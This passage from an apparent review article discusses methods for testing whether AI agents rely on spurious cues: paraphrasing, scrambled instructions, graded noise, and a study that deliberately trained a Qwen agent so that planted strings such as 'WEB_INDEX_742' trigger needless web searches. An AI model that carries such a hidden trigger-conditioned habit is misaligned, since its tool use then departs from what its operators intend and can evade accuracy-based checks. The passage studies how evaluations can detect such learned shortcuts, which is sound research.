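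Running rewritten code is a stronger check than reading it. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 kinds of rewriting throughout three projects and ran nearly 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same result as before. Ordinary requests have no such tests, which is one reason a language model could approve so many of the faulty paraphrases in Li and colleagues' study.

Adding words to a problem is as risky as replacing them. One part of GSM-Symbolic adds a clause meant to be irrelevant, and models often change their calculation because of it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The large drop in accuracy reappeared, but it shrank drastically once the author removed problems in which the clause might reasonably affect the answer. People also assume that a remark in a mathematics problem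 is there for a reason. Removing ambiguous problems is fair only if they are chosen without looking at the models' answers, because removing the problems that models failed would make any drop disappear.

A paraphrase can also keep its meaning for people but use a word the model can't interpret, so the household study separately tested its models on the replacement names.

### Scrambled text that models can still read

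Scrambling an instruction tests whether an agent can succeed without understanding it only if the agent can't recover the meaning. *Unnatural Error Correction* showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could often recover it. When GPT-4 received sentences with the letters of every word in random order, its reconstructions reduced the edit distance to the original by 95%. It also kept most of its accuracy when answering questions about scrambled passages. Most other models of the time failed at this level of scrambling.

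Reading mildly scrambled text hardly requires a strong model. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, studied text in which only the inner letters of words are rearranged. This preserves nearly all the information, because few English words become indistinguishable, and those that do, such as "form" and "from", tend to occur in such different contexts that the right one is obvious. Versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, lost less performance on such text than expected.

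Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka (2026), in *Image-Space Rule Discovery*, tested scrambled instructions on Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro. They gave it worksheets with printed instructions, such as to mark every point where two lines cross. They altered the instructions in four ways and collected 44 outputs for each change, four from each of 11 tasks. After a paraphrase, the editor still did the intended task in 36 of the 44 cases. When a key word changed the task, for example from a line's midpoint to its endpoints, the editor dropped the original task in 20 cases and kept doing it in 12. When the sentence gave the objects different roles, the editor dropped the original task in 34 cases and kept doing it in two.

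With scrambled instructions, the editor still changed the worksheet in 35 of 44 cases. Most people could guess what to do from one of these instructions, "red crossing point black lines small dot mark where meet". Two further sentences, which asked the editor to leave the existing lines alone and add only the requested marks, were not scrambled. The edits may therefore not show that the editor draws something regardless of the instruction, even though the paper describes them as made despite nonsense.

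The 35 edits also fit the opposite explanation, that the editor understood the scrambled instructions. Nine of the 11 tasks call for an edit and two require leaving the answer box empty, so an editor that understood every instruction would have made 36 edits. Because the count includes both right and wrong edits, it cannot distinguish the two explanations. Checking whether the edits were correct would help a great deal, because the editor rarely guesses the task correctly. On five of the marking and filling tasks, it succeeded about 88% of the time with proper instructions and 2.4% of the time when told only to edit the image.

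Increasing the damage step by step gives clearer evidence than testing a single level. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, did this with GPT-5-mini as a classifier, running it five times at each level and testing whether accuracy sloped downwards. It did on all four text datasets, which they damaged by dropping words and adding typos. On tables of numbers, accuracy declined significantly in only 49 of 138 classification tasks. The model may have been ignoring the numbers in the others. But its accuracy on those tasks also tended to be lower before any damage, which left less room for a decline, and a flat line can mean that the model never learned the task.

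When applying the same method to an agent, testers could also ask the model to restore the instruction at each level. If it can, the agent's continued success doesn't show whether it is ignoring the instruction. If neither the model nor a person can restore the instruction and the agent still does the right thing, the instruction probably wasn't guiding it. Using a complete, readable instruction for a different task avoids this problem because the model has nothing to repair.

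### Planting a cue on purpose

These controls remove rival explanations, but in most of the cases in the earlier sections nobody knows for certain what the agent had learned, so a test result could be a false alarm or a missed fault. Researchers can check a test by training an agent to have a known fault and seeing whether the test detects it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 mathematics problems. The reward depended only on the final answer. In some runs, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to every factual question and none to the mathematics problems. The cue was a source label reading "WEB_INDEX_742", the tag "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between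 two markers. In other runs, they instead added cues that suggest programming, such as the first line of a Python script, to the mathematics problems.

After training, the agent received each mathematics problem twice, once with the cue and once without it. Searching the web doesn't help with these problems, so any extra searches must come from the cue. The table shows how often the agent searched on problems like those in training and on GSM8K, with the figure for the cue listed first and the figure without it second.

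| Cue in training | Training-type problems (%) | Increase (points) | GSM8K (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer between markers | 23.4 / 1.7 | 21.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 | 9.5 |
| "WEB_INDEX_742" | 22.6 / 2.7 | 19.9 | 40.1 / 0.9 | 39.2 |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5 / 1.8 | 7.7 | 21.3 / 1.2 | 20.1 |

The same cues raised searches by at most 1.8 points in agents trained without them, and by at most 0.4 points in the original model. The habit therefore came from training, not from the cues' suggestive wording alone. Accuracy would have been a poor measure of the habit. On GSM8K, the source label raised searches by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem.

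The programming cues had almost no effect on the use of Python for factual questions. Over the 30 training steps, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly moved on mathematics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a cue attaches to a tool only once the agent has learned to use that tool well. To test this, they swapped the cues. Search cues on the mathematics problems still produced no shortcut. Programming cues on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, so a cue also seems to need some natural connection with the tool. "Learned to use well" may be too strong, since the agent could already solve about half the mathematics problems. But it hardly improved on them, so there was little success during training to reinforce the use of the tool or the cue.

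The shortcut also depended on a reliable cue. With the answer markers, the extra searches fell from 21.7 points to about 12 when 80 or 90% of the marked questions were factual, and to between 0 and 2 points at 70% or below. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Training with a second reward, which deducted half a point for each tool call that GPT-5 Nano judged unnecessary, removed the habit. The cues then raised searches by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on mathematics did not fall. But an agent that had stopped searching altogether would score just as well on these problems, so the result is convincing only if the agent still searches when it should.

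Researchers can use agents with a planted cue to check other tests, because they know what those tests should find. A good test should flag the agents that learned the cue and not those trained without it. The comparison with and without the cue did both here, but it was also the evidence that the agents had learned the cue. Planting a cue does not guarantee that an agent will learn to use it. Agents did not learn to use the programming cues, or the coloured squares that Xie and Alanwar put in a robot's images. A test is correct not to flag such a cue, so researchers need separate evidence that the agent uses it before they count a miss.

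The planted cues were also fixed strings, and the researchers knew what to remove. A tester examining a finished agent has to guess the cue, which may be a room's layout or a common word that no one would think to remove. A harder trial would use agents trained at different cue strengths. Applying renaming, paraphrasing and probing to these agents would show which methods flag those trained at 80% and above but not those trained at 70% and below.
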